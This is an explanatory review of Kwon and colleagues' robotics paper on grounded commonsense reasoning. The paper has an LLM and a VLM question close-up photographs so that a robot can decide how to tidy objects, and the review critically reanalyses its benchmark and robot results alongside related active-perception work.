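# "Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning" by Minae Kwon and co-authors (ICRA 2024)

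## What problem does the paper address?

*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (2023) is a robotics paper by Minae Kwon, Hengyuan Hu, Vivek Myers, Siddharth Karamcheti, Anca Dragan and Dorsa Sadigh, of Stanford University and UC Berkeley. It addresses how a robot that is tidying can work out what to do with an object when nobody has told it. The authors combine two pretrained models, GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) that takes in text and produces text, and InstructBLIP, a vision-language model (VLM) that takes in an image and text and produces text. The LLM writes questions about the objects on a surface, a camera takes closer pictures, the VLM answers from the pictures, and the LLM then picks an action.

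The motivating example is a robot told to clean up a desk that has a carefully built Lego sports car on it, partly hidden by a bag. Most people would see at once that they should leave the car alone, although taking it apart and putting the bricks in a box would also literally count as cleaning the desk. If a toddler had put the car together from a few chunky blocks, it could reasonably go back in the toy box. The right action therefore depends on details of the object. In *Toward Grounded Social Reasoning*, the first version of the paper, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) ask how a robot could find out those details and work out what they imply.

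### Telling a robot what people want

A robot usually gets such knowledge through its objective, the formal statement of what it should achieve. An engineer can write the objective by hand as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A person can instead demonstrate the task, and a learning algorithm then infers the objective from the demonstration. People can also give feedback on the robot's behavior, for example by choosing the better of two attempts or physically correcting the robot's arm.

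All of these require human effort before the robot sees the object. That works for coffee cups, but Lego sports cars are rare, and Kwon and colleagues point out that people find it hard to specify in advance which objects a robot might encounter. A robot that has watched someone clear away a hundred cups has learned little about model cars. It could ask the owner, whose answer would usually settle what to do with the car, but the authors consider such queries burdensome, and a desk with a dozen objects could mean a dozen interruptions.

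Kwon and colleagues instead put the question to an LLM to get a commonsense default, the action most people would think appropriate if they didn't know the particular owner's wishes. They call this normative behavior and contrast it with adapting to individual preferences. They expect an LLM to supply it because the model has trained on an enormous amount of text by people, much of it bearing on how people treat toys, trash and each other's belongings. They cite earlier evidence that LLMs' moral and social judgments match the beliefs of the population whose writing was in the training data. That finding supports the approach but also shows a limit, because "most people" here means the people who wrote the text.

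### An LLM in place of a reward function

The idea builds directly on *Reward Design with Language Models*, which Kwon, Xie and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. They used an LLM in place of the reward function in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Before training, the user writes a single prompt that either describes the desired behavior or gives a few examples of it. Hand-written code turns the agent's behavior into text, GPT-3 uses that text and the prompt to judge whether the behavior meets the user's objective, and more hand-written code converts the judgment into a reward of 1 or 0. They tested the method on the Ultimatum Game (one player proposes a split of some money and the other accepts or rejects it), on four matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and on a negotiation over books, hats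 and balls. The trained agents matched the user's objective 90%, 88% and 80% of the time on the three tasks, against 67%, 54% and 33% for the baselines, an average gain of about 35 percentage points. A conventional supervised model needed hundreds more examples to judge negotiations as accurately as GPT-3 did from three. In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style and rated how well agents fit it. Agents trained on that style averaged 3.72 out of 5, and agents trained on the opposite style averaged 1.56.

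In the earlier work on rewards, someone still had to state the objective, even if only with a phrase like "Pareto-optimality". With the messy desk, the instruction is only to clean the surface, and the LLM has to fill in what a decent job of cleaning would involve. Perception was also much easier in the earlier experiments. A negotiation over hats is almost text already, so a short piece of code could give the LLM everything that mattered, but there is no comparable piece of code for a desk with a bag on it. Kwon and colleagues had listed models that accept images as a direction for future work on rewards.

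Both papers fit a wider program. On a homepage from the PhD years at Stanford, Kwon describes an interest in "making AI systems easy to use for all humans" and asks whether people can communicate their objectives intuitively and whether agents can be trained to share them. In the doctoral thesis, *Scaling human feedback* (2023), Kwon argues that demonstrations, preference learning and the design of objectives or prompts all demand effort or expertise from users, and writes in the abstract that their cost is becoming unsustainable as AI spreads to more tasks. Kwon then lists an LLM-based method for defining objectives cheaply, a method that reduces the number of questions put to people, and an information-gathering algorithm that "eliminates the requirement for human intervention altogether". The abstract does not name the papers behind these items, but the first closely matches the work on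 rewards and the last matches the work on tidying.

Even one example with a sentence of explanation gives a robot a little information about the user who supplied it. If the robot asks nobody, it has no such information, and its behavior will be right for a particular household only to the extent that the household resembles the default.

### Why a better model is only half a cure

A robot has to describe the Lego car in words before it can query an LLM about it, because GPT-4, as used in the paper, never received an image. Grounding is the problem of connecting a language model's output to what is actually in the robot's surroundings. Kwon and colleagues give two reasons why the obvious solution, giving the LLM a VLM's description of a photograph of the desk, can fail.

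One problem is that the VLM may leave out a detail that matters. The photograph might show that the car is made of more than a thousand Lego bricks, while the VLM's description mentions only a toy car. An LLM working from that description would sensibly recommend putting the car in the toy box. This is a weakness of the VLM, and the authors acknowledge that more advanced models might reduce it.

The other is that the photograph may not show the detail. If the bag covers the part of the car that would show it, the authors think no VLM could supply the missing context.

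This second point holds however good the VLM is. Kwon and co-authors treat a VLM as a function that takes an image and a string of text and returns a string. Suppose a bag covers most of an elaborate Lego model on one desk, an identical bag covers most of a toddler's toy on another, and the parts still in view happen to look the same. The two photographs are then identical, so the VLM has to give the same answer for both desks, or at best the same probability, when asked "Is the car built from intricate Lego pieces?" A better model would estimate that probability more accurately, perhaps from the general look of the desk, but it could not tell one desk from the other. To do that, the robot has to make a new observation by moving the bag or its own camera. Roboticists call choosing and making new observations in this way active perception.

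In practice the two obstacles shade into each other. The project page for *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* describes the second one as covering images that are too zoomed out as well as objects that are partly hidden, and its examples of a remedy are a close-up of a sheet of paper, a view down into a bag and a look behind a box to see a camera. Writing on a distant sheet of paper may be only a few pixels high. A stronger VLM could read somewhat smaller writing than a weak one, up to the point where the pixels no longer distinguish one letter from another. VLMs have improved a great deal since 2023, which shrinks the first obstacle and moves the boundary in cases like the sheet of paper, but the far side of the bag is as invisible as it ever was. (Some relevant facts are not in any photograph, such as whether the builder has lost interest in the car.)

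### What SayCan and Inner Monologue left open

Robotics researchers had already begun to connect LLMs to the physical world. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known attempt, SayCan, which was built to stop a language model from proposing things a robot cannot do. For example, an LLM told about a spilled drink may well suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. For each of the robot's skills, SayCan uses the LLM to estimate how likely the skill is to be a useful next step for the instruction, and a learned value function to estimate how likely it is to succeed from the robot's current state. The system multiplies the two estimates, carries out the skill with the highest product and repeats. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions, compared with 67% without the value functions.

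SayCan grounds its choices in what is possible. This does little for the Lego car, since a robot may be able to pick the car up, and a high chance of success doesn't show whether it should. Ahn and colleagues also acknowledge that SayCan gets feedback from its surroundings only through the value functions at the current step, so if a skill fails or the scene changes, the system may never detect it.

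*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) addressed that last problem by updating the LLM's prompt while the robot worked, adding whether the last action had succeeded, which objects were in view, and what a person had just said. In tests on a real tabletop, the robot had to finish a stack of blocks and sort food from condiments. Its success rate was 20% with a single description at the start and 90% with object recognition and success detection throughout. Many of the failures without updated descriptions happened because objects hidden at the start were left out of the plan, which is the same difficulty as the bag on the desk.

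Inner Monologue also let the LLM ask its own questions about the scene, which either a person or a visual question-answering model could answer. In the experiments, only people answered them. Kwon and colleagues therefore describe Inner Monologue and a similar system as needing a human annotator or access to a simulator. This is true of the questions that the LLM wrote itself, but it is a little too broad as a description of the whole system, because the tabletop robot used an ordinary object-recognition model to list the objects in view. Huang and colleagues left a fully automated version to future work, and they did not have the LLM decide where to move a camera to find an answer. TidyBot, a 2023 robot, did zoom in on objects to categorize them. The remaining problem was to let the question determine the view, so that a model would work out what information it was missing about the sports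 car and then move the camera to get it.

### From "social" to "commonsense" reasoning

The authors posted the paper on 14 June 2023 as *Toward Grounded Social Reasoning* and revised it under its present title on 19 February 2024. They presented it at ICRA, the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation, that year. The abstract changed only in its vocabulary, with "not socially appropriate" becoming "not appropriate" in the description of taking the sports car apart. The dataset of 70 surfaces, the two robot scenes and the average improvements in the abstract stayed the same.

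In the introduction to the first version, Kwon and colleagues set aside the option of asking a person and ask how to give robots the social commonsense to know what to do "without any human intervention". The title later changed, but the project page, which uses the new one, still describes the problem as reaching the right conclusion "without human supervision".

The discussion at the end of the first version is more modest. There the authors wrote that a robot's basic reasoning skills could later be personalized to an individual, and that a robot should sometimes ask.

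What counts as a failure depends on whether the default is meant to replace the owner's instructions or only to precede them. In one of the paper's examples, a robot throws a browning, half-eaten banana in the trash. Suppose the owner had been saving it for banana bread. The robot got it wrong if the aim is to know what to do without any human intervention. But if the aim is a sensible starting point for later personalization, the robot acted correctly on the information it had, and an instruction from the owner would have changed the outcome.

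## How does the robot decide what to look at and what to do?

*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* describes a loop that alternates between two models and a camera. The loop starts with a photograph of the whole surface and an instruction such as "clean the surface", and it ends with one tidying action for each object. The authors tried training InstructBLIP further on their own photographs, but they saw no noticeable gain and used the original model.

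They describe the models as functions. If A∗ is the set of all strings of text and I is the set of all images, then

LLM: A∗ → A∗

VLM: I × A∗ → A∗

Each arrow runs from a model's input to its output. Only the VLM receives images, so all the LLM's information about the desk comes from one string, the context Cⁱ, where i is the number of rounds completed.

### One round of the loop

The initial context, C⁰, describes the scene. In the general method, the VLM writes this description from the scene photograph, im⁰. In the experiments, C⁰ was only a list of object names, such as scrunchie, lotion, Vaseline and brush. The authors supplied the correct names so that the LLM would not base its questions on a mistaken list.

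The LLM takes the context and writes a set of follow-up questions, Qⁱ, with one question qⁱₖ for each object k. The prompt gives the goal as tidying the desk "in a socially appropriate manner", a phrase from the paper's older vocabulary. It limits the LLM to questions that a photograph can answer and forbids asking whether an object is currently in use. In the prompt's worked example, the LLM reasons that a partially eaten apple belongs in the trash and an intact one doesn't, then asks whether this apple is partially eaten. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, is used here to make the LLM ask about a fact that the robot's action depends on. When given a plainer prompt for comparison, with no mention of tidying, the LLM asked things like whether a toy train set was made of plastic.

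Next, the LLM picks a camera angle for each question from five choices: front, back, left, right or top. Its input includes only the object names and the question, so it picks the view that would usually work for that kind of object. For example, it should choose the top to check whether an opaque mug is empty, but it has no information about whether a lamp hangs over the mug. The robot then moves its camera to the chosen side of the object and takes a close-up, imⁱₖ.

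The VLM then receives the close-up and the question, with an instruction to answer yes, no or unknown. It doesn't write a free answer. Instead, the program looks up the probability that the VLM assigns to each of the three words and keeps the most probable:

answer = whichever of {yes, no, unknown} has the highest P(answer | prompt, image)

*InstructBLIP* (2023), the paper that introduced the VLM, uses the same kind of ranking for multiple-choice tests. Ranking always yields one of the listed answers, but it discards how far the top answer was ahead. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 produce the same "yes" as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

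The program adds the answers to the context to form Cⁱ⁺¹, and the next round begins. After five rounds, the LLM gets the questions and answers about one object, along with a list of possible actions prepared in advance, and chooses the most appropriate action.

That last step can take some judgment. The sample prompt in the appendix describes a scrunchie as neatly placed and stained, with no loose threads. One option is to leave a neatly coiled scrunchie where it is, and another is to clean a stained one. Both descriptions fit, so the LLM has to decide whether the neatness or the stains matter more, using only its general knowledge of what people do with scrunchies.

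### A toy train set in five rounds

The appendix gives a full record for a toy train set on a children's play desk, one of the two scenes the authors built for a real robot.

| Round | Follow-up question | Angle | VLM's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are the pieces connected and arranged in a layout? | Top | Yes |
| 2 | Are all the pieces present? | Top | Yes |
| 3 | Does the set have a designated storage container or area? | Front | No |
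| 4 | Does it have any battery-operated components? | Top | No |
| 5 | Does it have any additional accessories or components? | Top | Yes |

The right choice was to leave the arranged set as it is. The LLM's other options were to connect disconnected pieces, assemble scattered pieces, leave the set in its packaging, or repair or replace damaged pieces.

The first answer settles everything except whether the set is damaged. If the pieces are connected and laid out, they are neither disconnected nor scattered, and the set is not in its packaging. None of the LLM's questions is about whether anything is broken. The second question comes closest, since a set with missing pieces might need replacements, but you can't tell from a photograph that all the pieces are present unless you know how many there should be.

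The other three questions don't help the robot choose among the five options. One is whether the train set has a designated area, but every option ends with the set in "a designated area". The other two are about batteries and accessories, which no option mentions. The plainer prompt had already produced a question close to the one about batteries in its second round, when it asked whether the set is battery-operated. So by round four, the prompt with reasoning about tidying had produced much the same kind of question as the prompt without it.

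Two features of the prompts help explain this. The LLM generates its questions without having the list of options, so it cannot target the differences between them. The prompt also requires a new question about every object in every round, even when there is nothing useful left to ask. The appendix's other full example, a banana on a kitchen desk, has the same problem. The LLM first generates a question about whether the banana is partially eaten or peeled, then about whether it is overripe, starting to brown, moldy or surrounded by fruit flies. The VLM's "yes" to the first question is already a strong reason to throw the banana away.

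The first question about the train set also shows the effect of the ban on asking about use. The LLM's reasoning was that the set should stay out if a child is playing with it and go into storage otherwise. Because the LLM could not ask whether a child was playing with the set, its question was about whether the set was connected, which is visible and tends to go with play. A connected layout is decent evidence that a child means to come back, but a child who has lost interest may leave the same layout on the desk.

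### From a sentence to a moving arm

The LLM's choice is a sentence, and a robot arm needs positions in space. The authors bridge the gap with a small set of hand-written commands. A language model (GPT-3, according to the appendix) receives the sentence, a description of the commands and three worked examples, and writes a short program. "Dispose of the coffee cup" becomes three calls:

`robot.set_designated("recycling bin")`

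`robot.cleanup("coffee cup")`

`robot.done()`

The first call sets the destination, the second puts the cup there, and the third ends the program. The two other commands are `relocate`, which moves an object that the owner is keeping, and `leave_alone`, which does nothing to the object. Separate commands move the camera to one side of an object and photograph it.

The arm is a Franka Emika Panda with seven joints and a Robotiq gripper. For each object and destination, the researchers specified where the gripper should close and where it should open, and planning software finds a smooth, collision-free path between the two. The grip depends on the purpose as well as the object. For example, the arm should grip a soda can across the top to drop it in a recycling bin, but along the side to slide it onto a shelf.

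None of the five commands in the program returns any information. If the can slips out of the gripper, the program continues to the next line, and there are no later questions that could reveal the mistake. In this respect, the method is a step backward from the earlier Inner Monologue, which fed the success or failure of each action back to its LLM.

The commands also cover far fewer actions than the LLM can choose from. Cleaning a stained scrunchie is a sensible answer, but the robot can only leave, move or discard an object. The prompt lets GPT-3 skip an instruction if no command fits.

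People made many of the other decisions too. An expert entered the position of every object, although Kwon and co-authors note that existing perception software could estimate these positions. They worked out by hand how far the camera should move to reach each side of each object. The prompt for GPT-3 also lists the permitted destinations for each object, so in one of its worked examples an apple can go only to the counter or the trash. The paper is inconsistent about which bin is correct in the banana example. Its illustration of the robot at work ends with the banana going into the recycling bin, but the appendix marks the landfill bin as correct for the same scene.

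The correct object names in C⁰ may have helped the LLM more than they appear to. The play desk held both a "car" and a "sports car", and the LLM could guess from those names alone that the two deserve different treatment. The list also includes objects that are barely visible in the scene photograph. The experiments therefore tested whether the loop could find out more about objects it had been told about, but not whether a robot could discover those objects itself.

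The robot also cannot rearrange the scene to see better. It can only move its camera around the bag that hides the Lego car. A view from the back is enough if the bag hides just the front of the car, but if the car is inside the bag or a closed box, it will not appear in any of the five photographs.

### When to stop looking

The experimenter sets the number of rounds beforehand. The loop doesn't measure how sure the LLM is, so an obvious case gets as many questions as a hard one. The play desk has five objects, so five rounds produce 25 questions and 25 close-ups, including the four close-ups of the train set that came after the useful one.

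Some other systems, such as *CommCP* (2026), do have a stopping rule. *CommCP* is a method for teams of robots that explore a space to answer questions. A VLM estimates the probability of each of four answers and the probability that the current view contains the necessary information, which is the view's relevance. The robot multiplies each answer's probability by the relevance and stops working on a question when exactly one answer scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, an answer with probability 0.9 from a view with relevance 0.5 scores 0.45, so the robot keeps looking. The relevance estimate would be valuable in the tidying loop because it would show whether the VLM favored "no" after a clear view or while the camera faced the back of a bag.

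How well a rule like this works depends on how accurate its probabilities are. *Prune-Then-Plan* (2025), which also concerns robots that explore to answer questions, cites a series of studies in which VLMs were often overconfident. A tidying robot that stopped at the first confident answer would take many fewer photographs, but it would miss later views that might reveal a mistake.

### Can the LLM rely on the answers?

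The final prompt introduces the VLM's answers as "some information" about the object and asks the LLM to choose on that basis. It includes no warning that an answer might be wrong. A "yes" that barely beat "no" therefore counts as much as one the VLM gave with near certainty.

Yes-or-no questions are risky because some VLMs lean heavily toward yes. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, another VLM from 2023, on six sets of questions for which about half the correct answers were yes. On three of the sets, it answered yes more than 90% of the time. InstructBLIP appears less extreme, since four of its ten answers about the train set and the banana are no. But any bias toward yes would make the robot's behavior depend on how the LLM words its questions. For example, the robot would tend to throw apples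 away if the question were "Is the apple partially eaten?" and keep them if it were "Is the apple intact?"

The third possible answer, "unknown", is meant for cases where the photograph doesn't help. In those two examples InstructBLIP never gave it, even when asked whether all the pieces of the train set were present. Newer models have trouble with this too. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 questions about indoor scenes that a robot should decline to answer, including what is inside a closed box. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six models in their main comparison, declined 43% of them, while people declined 91%. On questions that would require handling something, such as opening the box, Gemini declined 61% and people 99%.

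Those models weren't specifically encouraged to decline, whereas the tidying prompt offers "unknown" as an answer. When Wu and colleagues gave one smaller model an explicit instruction about declining, it declined 76% of the unanswerable questions instead of 29%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 57%. An "unknown" option probably helps, but a robot that uses it will also give up on some questions it could have answered from its photographs.

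*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a good LLM can work around an unreliable VLM, using almost the same division of labor. In its benchmark, VisualNoiseQA, a text-only LLM has to answer a multiple-choice question about an image by questioning a VLM. The VLM answers each query five times. The LLM sees one of the replies and how many of the five agree with it, and it can make up to 100 queries before answering.

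The benchmark has 1,000 items, drawn from five existing datasets and split evenly between two VLMs of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-122B was the strongest LLM overall. When prompted to track the probability of each option, it got between 49% and 68% right, depending on the VLM and question type. The VLMs alone got between 20% and 36%, and people who questioned them without seeing the image got between 69% and 92%. For each VLM and question type, the LLM scored between 22 and 42 percentage points higher than the VLM alone.

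Both gaps are larger than they would be on ordinary photographs because of how Nguyen and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a question only if the VLM gave the right option between one and five times in eleven attempts, which guarantees a poor score for the VLM. They also required that at least one person had solved it by questioning the VLM, although different people then provided the human scores. The results are good evidence that careful questioning can recover a correct answer from inconsistent ones, but they don't show how often a tidying robot would need to do this.

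On one item, a person had to work out how a woman's boots and jeans were positioned by questioning the VLM. Its first answer was that the jeans were worn over the boots, with four of five replies agreeing. Its next was that the boots were worn over the jeans, with all five agreeing. The person dropped that line of questioning, asked what was near the boots and what was near the jeans, and correctly concluded that they lay side by side. Two LLMs also got contradictory answers on this item and detected the contradictions, but both reached a wrong answer. The person's tactic would be hard to use in the tidying loop, because its LLM is limited to yes-or-no questions and never receives an open description of a close-up.

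Choosing each question by how much information it should yield may not prevent wasted rounds like those on the train set. Nguyen and colleagues tried a method of that kind, and with Qwen3.5-122B it did worse than tracking probabilities for every combination of VLM and question type. Letting the LLM decide when to stop is also risky. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was already more than 70% confident after one reply on 46% of everyday-scene items, and it was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. People averaged 5.7 queries per item, so five rounds is a reasonable number, but the problem is that the tidying loop uses five for every object.

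The study did not include the strongest current LLMs and deliberately used modest VLMs. In a small pilot with a more capable VLM, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, questioning by Qwen3.5-122B raised accuracy on charts from 38% to 69% but lowered it from 85% to 81% on questions about images from different cultures. Questioning by an LLM is most useful where the VLM is weak. Where the VLM is strong, it can lead the LLM to abandon a correct answer.

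## Did looking more closely improve the robot's decisions?

The main test in *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* used photographs instead of a robot. The authors built a dataset, MessySurfaces, so they could run the loop on hundreds of real objects, with a stored close-up replacing each camera movement. They recruited 51 people, who photographed 70 cluttered surfaces: 45 office desks, 8 kitchen counters, 5 bedroom tables, and 4 each of bathroom counters, living room tables and dining tables. For each surface, the photographer picked four to six objects, then took one picture of the whole scene and five close-ups of each object, one from each angle the LLM can choose.

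These close-ups are probably better than a robot's would be, because a person with a camera will lean past a bag and keep the object in the frame without thinking about it. MessySurfaces is therefore a better test of whether a good close-up helps than of whether a robot can take one.

An LLM wrote the answer options by describing five states each object might be in and a suitable action for each. A cup, for example, might be clean and empty (leave it), full of a drink (put it on a coaster), empty with dried residue (clean and dry it), full of pens (organize them) or chipped (throw it away). Five annotators looked at the photographs and chose the pair that fit best, and the majority's choice became the correct answer. If two answers tied for the most votes, both counted as correct. Annotators could also reject all five options. The authors dropped the 16 questions where most annotators did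 so, leaving 308 of the original 324.

With options like these, the benchmark is largely a test of recognizing an object's state, because once you know that the cup is full of pens, you know the right action. The annotators also rated how appropriate each action was for its own state, and the average was 4.1 out of 5, not far below the 4.4 for the correct options. Such a test should suit a method that collects visual facts, since a photograph from above easily shows whether a cup holds pens or coffee, while a photograph of the whole desk may not.

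### What the authors compared

The authors compared the full method with four reduced versions:

- The LLM asks about tidying as usual, but the VLM always gets the front close-up.
- The LLM gets the plainer prompt and asks generic questions, such as whether the cup has a logo.
- The LLM asks about tidying, but the VLM answers from the scene image alone.
- The LLM asks nothing and chooses an action knowing only the names of the objects.

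People also took part in two ways. In the human oracle, a person sees all the photographs and answers the tidying question directly, without an LLM. This gives an idea of how well anyone could do against the majority labels. In the Oracle VLM, people answer the loop's follow-up questions in place of InstructBLIP, but GPT-4 still chooses the action. This simulates a robot with nearly perfect vision.

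The authors ran the comparisons with both InstructBLIP and the Oracle VLM and report the average gains across the two. They say the method's advantage was smaller with InstructBLIP. The fully automatic system therefore gained less than the published averages.

### Where the 12.9% comes from

The abstract reports an average improvement of 12.9% on MessySurfaces and 15% on the robot "over baselines that do not use active perception". The body of the paper gives the separate gains after five rounds:

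| Full method compared with | Gain on MessySurfaces | p-value | Gain on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 27.7% | below 0.01 | 13.5% |
| Generic questions | 5% | above 0.05 | 13.5% |
| Scene image only | 6% | above 0.05 | 18% |

The paper doesn't show how the authors reached the two headline figures, but simple averages reproduce both exactly: (27.7 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 12.9 and (13.5 + 13.5 + 18) / 3 = 15. This is a reconstruction, though two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. (The paper writes the gains as percentages, but they are almost certainly percentage points of accuracy.)

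If the reconstruction is right, the 12.9% is a poor measure of how much looking more closely helped. More than two-thirds of the total comes from the comparison with a robot that asks nothing, and that robot lacks both questions and close-ups. The comparison with generic questions seems intended to isolate the wording of the questions, which suggests that this version kept its close-ups. In that case, the abstract's description doesn't fit that comparison. Only the comparison with the scene image changes the view while keeping the type of question the same, and its 6-point gain was not statistically significant.

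A result that misses significance can still reflect a real effect. If accuracy is near 50% and two versions of the loop are treated as separate samples of 308 objects, the standard error of the difference between them is about 4 points. An observed gain of 6 points is therefore compatible with a true gain from slightly below zero to about 14. Comparing the versions object by object could narrow that range. A 6-point gain amounts to 18 or 19 of the 308 objects, and the benchmark is too small to measure an effect of that size precisely.

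Asking questions had a much larger effect. Subtracting one gain from the other shows that the version with only the scene image was already about 22 points ahead of the version with no questions. That is a large lead, given that InstructBLIP's answers from the scene image were right only 52% of the time. Some of the gain must come from the useful answers, especially the human ones in the Oracle VLM condition. But some may come from the questions themselves, which give GPT-4 something specific to reason about when it would otherwise have only the word "cup". The authors didn't test a version with random answers, which would have separated these two explanations. They also didn't include a robot that leaves everything where it is, which would be a natural comparison for objects on a desk.

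*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* reports absolute accuracy only as lines on a graph. In the publicly archived copy, the vertical axis labels stop at 60%, so even the human oracle probably stayed below 80%. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The authors were puzzled that the human oracle did not do better, and suspected that the right action for some objects is partly a matter of taste.

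### From a better view to a better decision

A close-up can change what the robot does only if it makes a question answerable, the VLM answers correctly, and the answer affects the LLM's choice. Kwon and colleagues took measurements at each step, and the benefit shrinks over the three steps.

Annotators judged whether each photograph was enough to answer a given question. They found 35.5% more questions answerable from the close-up angle the LLM chose than from the scene image, and 31% more from the front close-up, both with p below 0.01. The paper also describes 68% of objects as occluded in the scene images, but a footnote defines this as how often annotators thought a question could not be answered from the scene image. The figure therefore also includes objects in plain view that were too small or facing the wrong way.

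InstructBLIP made only modest use of the better photographs. The authors tested two variants, which differ in the language model inside them, on the yes, no or unknown questions. Their accuracy was:

| Photograph | Flan-T5 variant | Vicuna variant |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 51.95% | 47.98% |
| Angles the LLM did not choose | 54.08% | 50.94% |
| Angle the LLM chose | 56.30% | 53.21% |
| Front | 56.74% | 52.64% |

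Close-ups improved accuracy by 4 or 5 points, so the authors overstate the gain when they write that close-ups greatly improve accuracy. The Flan-T5 variant, which they used in the main experiments, still got 44% of the questions wrong with the LLM's preferred view. The authors suspect that the photographs, especially the close-ups, were unlike the images InstructBLIP had trained on. About half of the Flan-T5 variant's gain also appears with the angles that the LLM rejected, so much of the benefit comes simply from being close to the object.

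Letting the LLM choose the angle did not improve accuracy over always using the front. The front was 0.44 points more accurate with one variant and 0.57 points less accurate with the other. With 308 objects and five rounds, 0.44 points is about seven questions out of 1,540. The LLM's choices did make somewhat more questions answerable (35.5% against 31%), so a stronger VLM might have made better use of them. The LLM may also have often chosen the front, in which case the two methods would often have used the same photograph. Using the front is also convenient when a person has already decided which side that is, but a robot facing a crumpled jacket would have to work it out.

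InstructBLIP was wrong more than 40% of the time, yet having people answer the follow-up questions instead brought the loop only about 5 points closer to the human oracle. One likely reason is that many of the questions, such as the one about the batteries in the toy train set, had little to do with the choice among the five actions. If so, replacing InstructBLIP with a modern VLM and changing nothing else would not raise the MessySurfaces score by much.

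The annotators rated the questions more highly than this suggests. On average, 82% agreed that the LLM's reasoning was valid and 87% that it was appropriate, and they rated its questions significantly more useful and relevant than the generic ones. Yet the better questions raised accuracy by only 5 points, again not a statistically significant gain. The ratings also fell from round to round. The authors suggest that there isn't much left to ask about a keyboard unless you can touch it or talk to the people in the room.

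### Eleven objects on a real robot

The robot experiment looks more favorable to active perception, which scored 18 points higher than the scene image. But it involved only 11 objects on two surfaces, which the authors arranged to require complex reasoning while leaving no doubt about the right action. One surface held toys, including a simple MEGA Bloks structure and a Lego scale model of an Italian sports car, and the other held trash for the robot to sort. As with MessySurfaces, the score was the share of correct multiple-choice answers, so a correct choice counted even if the arm then dropped the object.

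Each object accounts for about 9 points in a single VLM condition. The two VLM conditions together had 22 decisions, each accounting for about 4.5 points of the average, so the gains of 13.5 points correspond to three decisions and the gain of 18 points to four. (Three out of 22 is 13.6%, but averaging the rounded figures 9% and 18% gives 13.5%.) Even if the close-ups corrected four decisions and made none worse, a simple sign test would give p = 0.125. The evidence is even weaker than this because the same object can count twice, once for each VLM condition.

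With the Oracle VLM, the loop matched the human oracle on these objects. The advantage was again smaller with InstructBLIP. If that includes the advantage over the scene image, InstructBLIP can account for at most one of the four decisions. In that case, moving the camera improved the net result by at most one object out of 11 when the whole system ran without human answers.

### Do newer models look more effectively?

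GPT-4 and InstructBLIP date from 2023. A current multimodal model could process all six photographs of an object and choose an action directly. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of MessySurfaces with such a model, so the best recent evidence comes from other tasks.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ESI-BENCH*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 on 3,081 tasks in simulated buildings. An agent starts in one place with a question about the scene, such as whether a chestnut is inside a glass, and can take up to 30 steps before answering. It can walk around, turn its camera and handle objects. The researchers compared this with giving the model a single starting view, 30 views along a random path, or the views along a path planned to reveal the answer. On the tasks about partly hidden objects, accuracy was:

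| | Starting view | 30 random-path views | Self-chosen views | Planned views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.6% | 26.3% | 47.4% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.5% | 32.6% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| People | 37.9% | 34.7% | 80.0% | 87.4% |

Here, choosing where to look added 15 points for GPT-5 and 40 for Gemini 3.1, much more than the 6 points on MessySurfaces. Part of the difference comes from task selection, because annotators threw out any task that a model could solve from prior knowledge or visual bias alone, whereas many objects on an ordinary desk need no second look. Still, the results strongly support the argument for active perception. Thirty extra photographs barely helped when nobody had chosen them with the question in mind. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2026), in *More Views, More Problems?*, also found that current methods for combining several views are brittle.

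With the planned views, both models did about as well as people, with exceptions such as judging whether three objects form an equilateral triangle, where GPT-5 scored only 26%. The models' main weakness was finding those views themselves. When judging whether one object was inside another, GPT-5 scored 42.5% with views it chose and 95% with the planned ones.

Hong and colleagues also found that the models tended to stop too early, with high confidence, and to keep moving in the same direction, while people looked for a view that might prove them wrong. One model guessed that a piano was a cupboard, moved backward and to the left, and became more certain of its answer. The tidying loop can't stop early, but nothing prevents it from looking from the same side repeatedly. For the toy train set, the LLM chose the top view in four of five rounds.

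A VLM that can see what is wrong with its current view may choose the next one better than the tidying loop's LLM, which had no image to work from. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026) built VAP-TAMP, which uses Gemini to check facts before and after each of a mobile robot's actions. To check whether a cup is on a table, for example, the system prompts the VLM with five wordings of the question. If the answers agree, it prompts the VLM to judge whether the view is good enough to answer the question. If the answers disagree or the view is inadequate, the VLM suggests a direction and the robot moves.

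Oloo and colleagues compared these guided choices with a greedy method that visits a preset series of viewpoints around the object. The greedy method used 4.35 views on average, and the guided one resolved its uncertainty with fewer. That reduction is useful, but it doesn't show whether guidance would beat a single well-placed front view, which was the hard baseline to beat in 2023. In 100 real-world trials of four household tasks, such as fetching a cup and cutting a lemon, VAP-TAMP succeeded 88% of the time. OK-Robot, which has no active perception, succeeded 76% of the time, and COWP, which plans tasks but not the robot's motions, succeeded 69% of the time. Active perception probably contributed to the 12-point lead over OK-Robot, but the systems also differ in how they track the scene and recover from mistakes.

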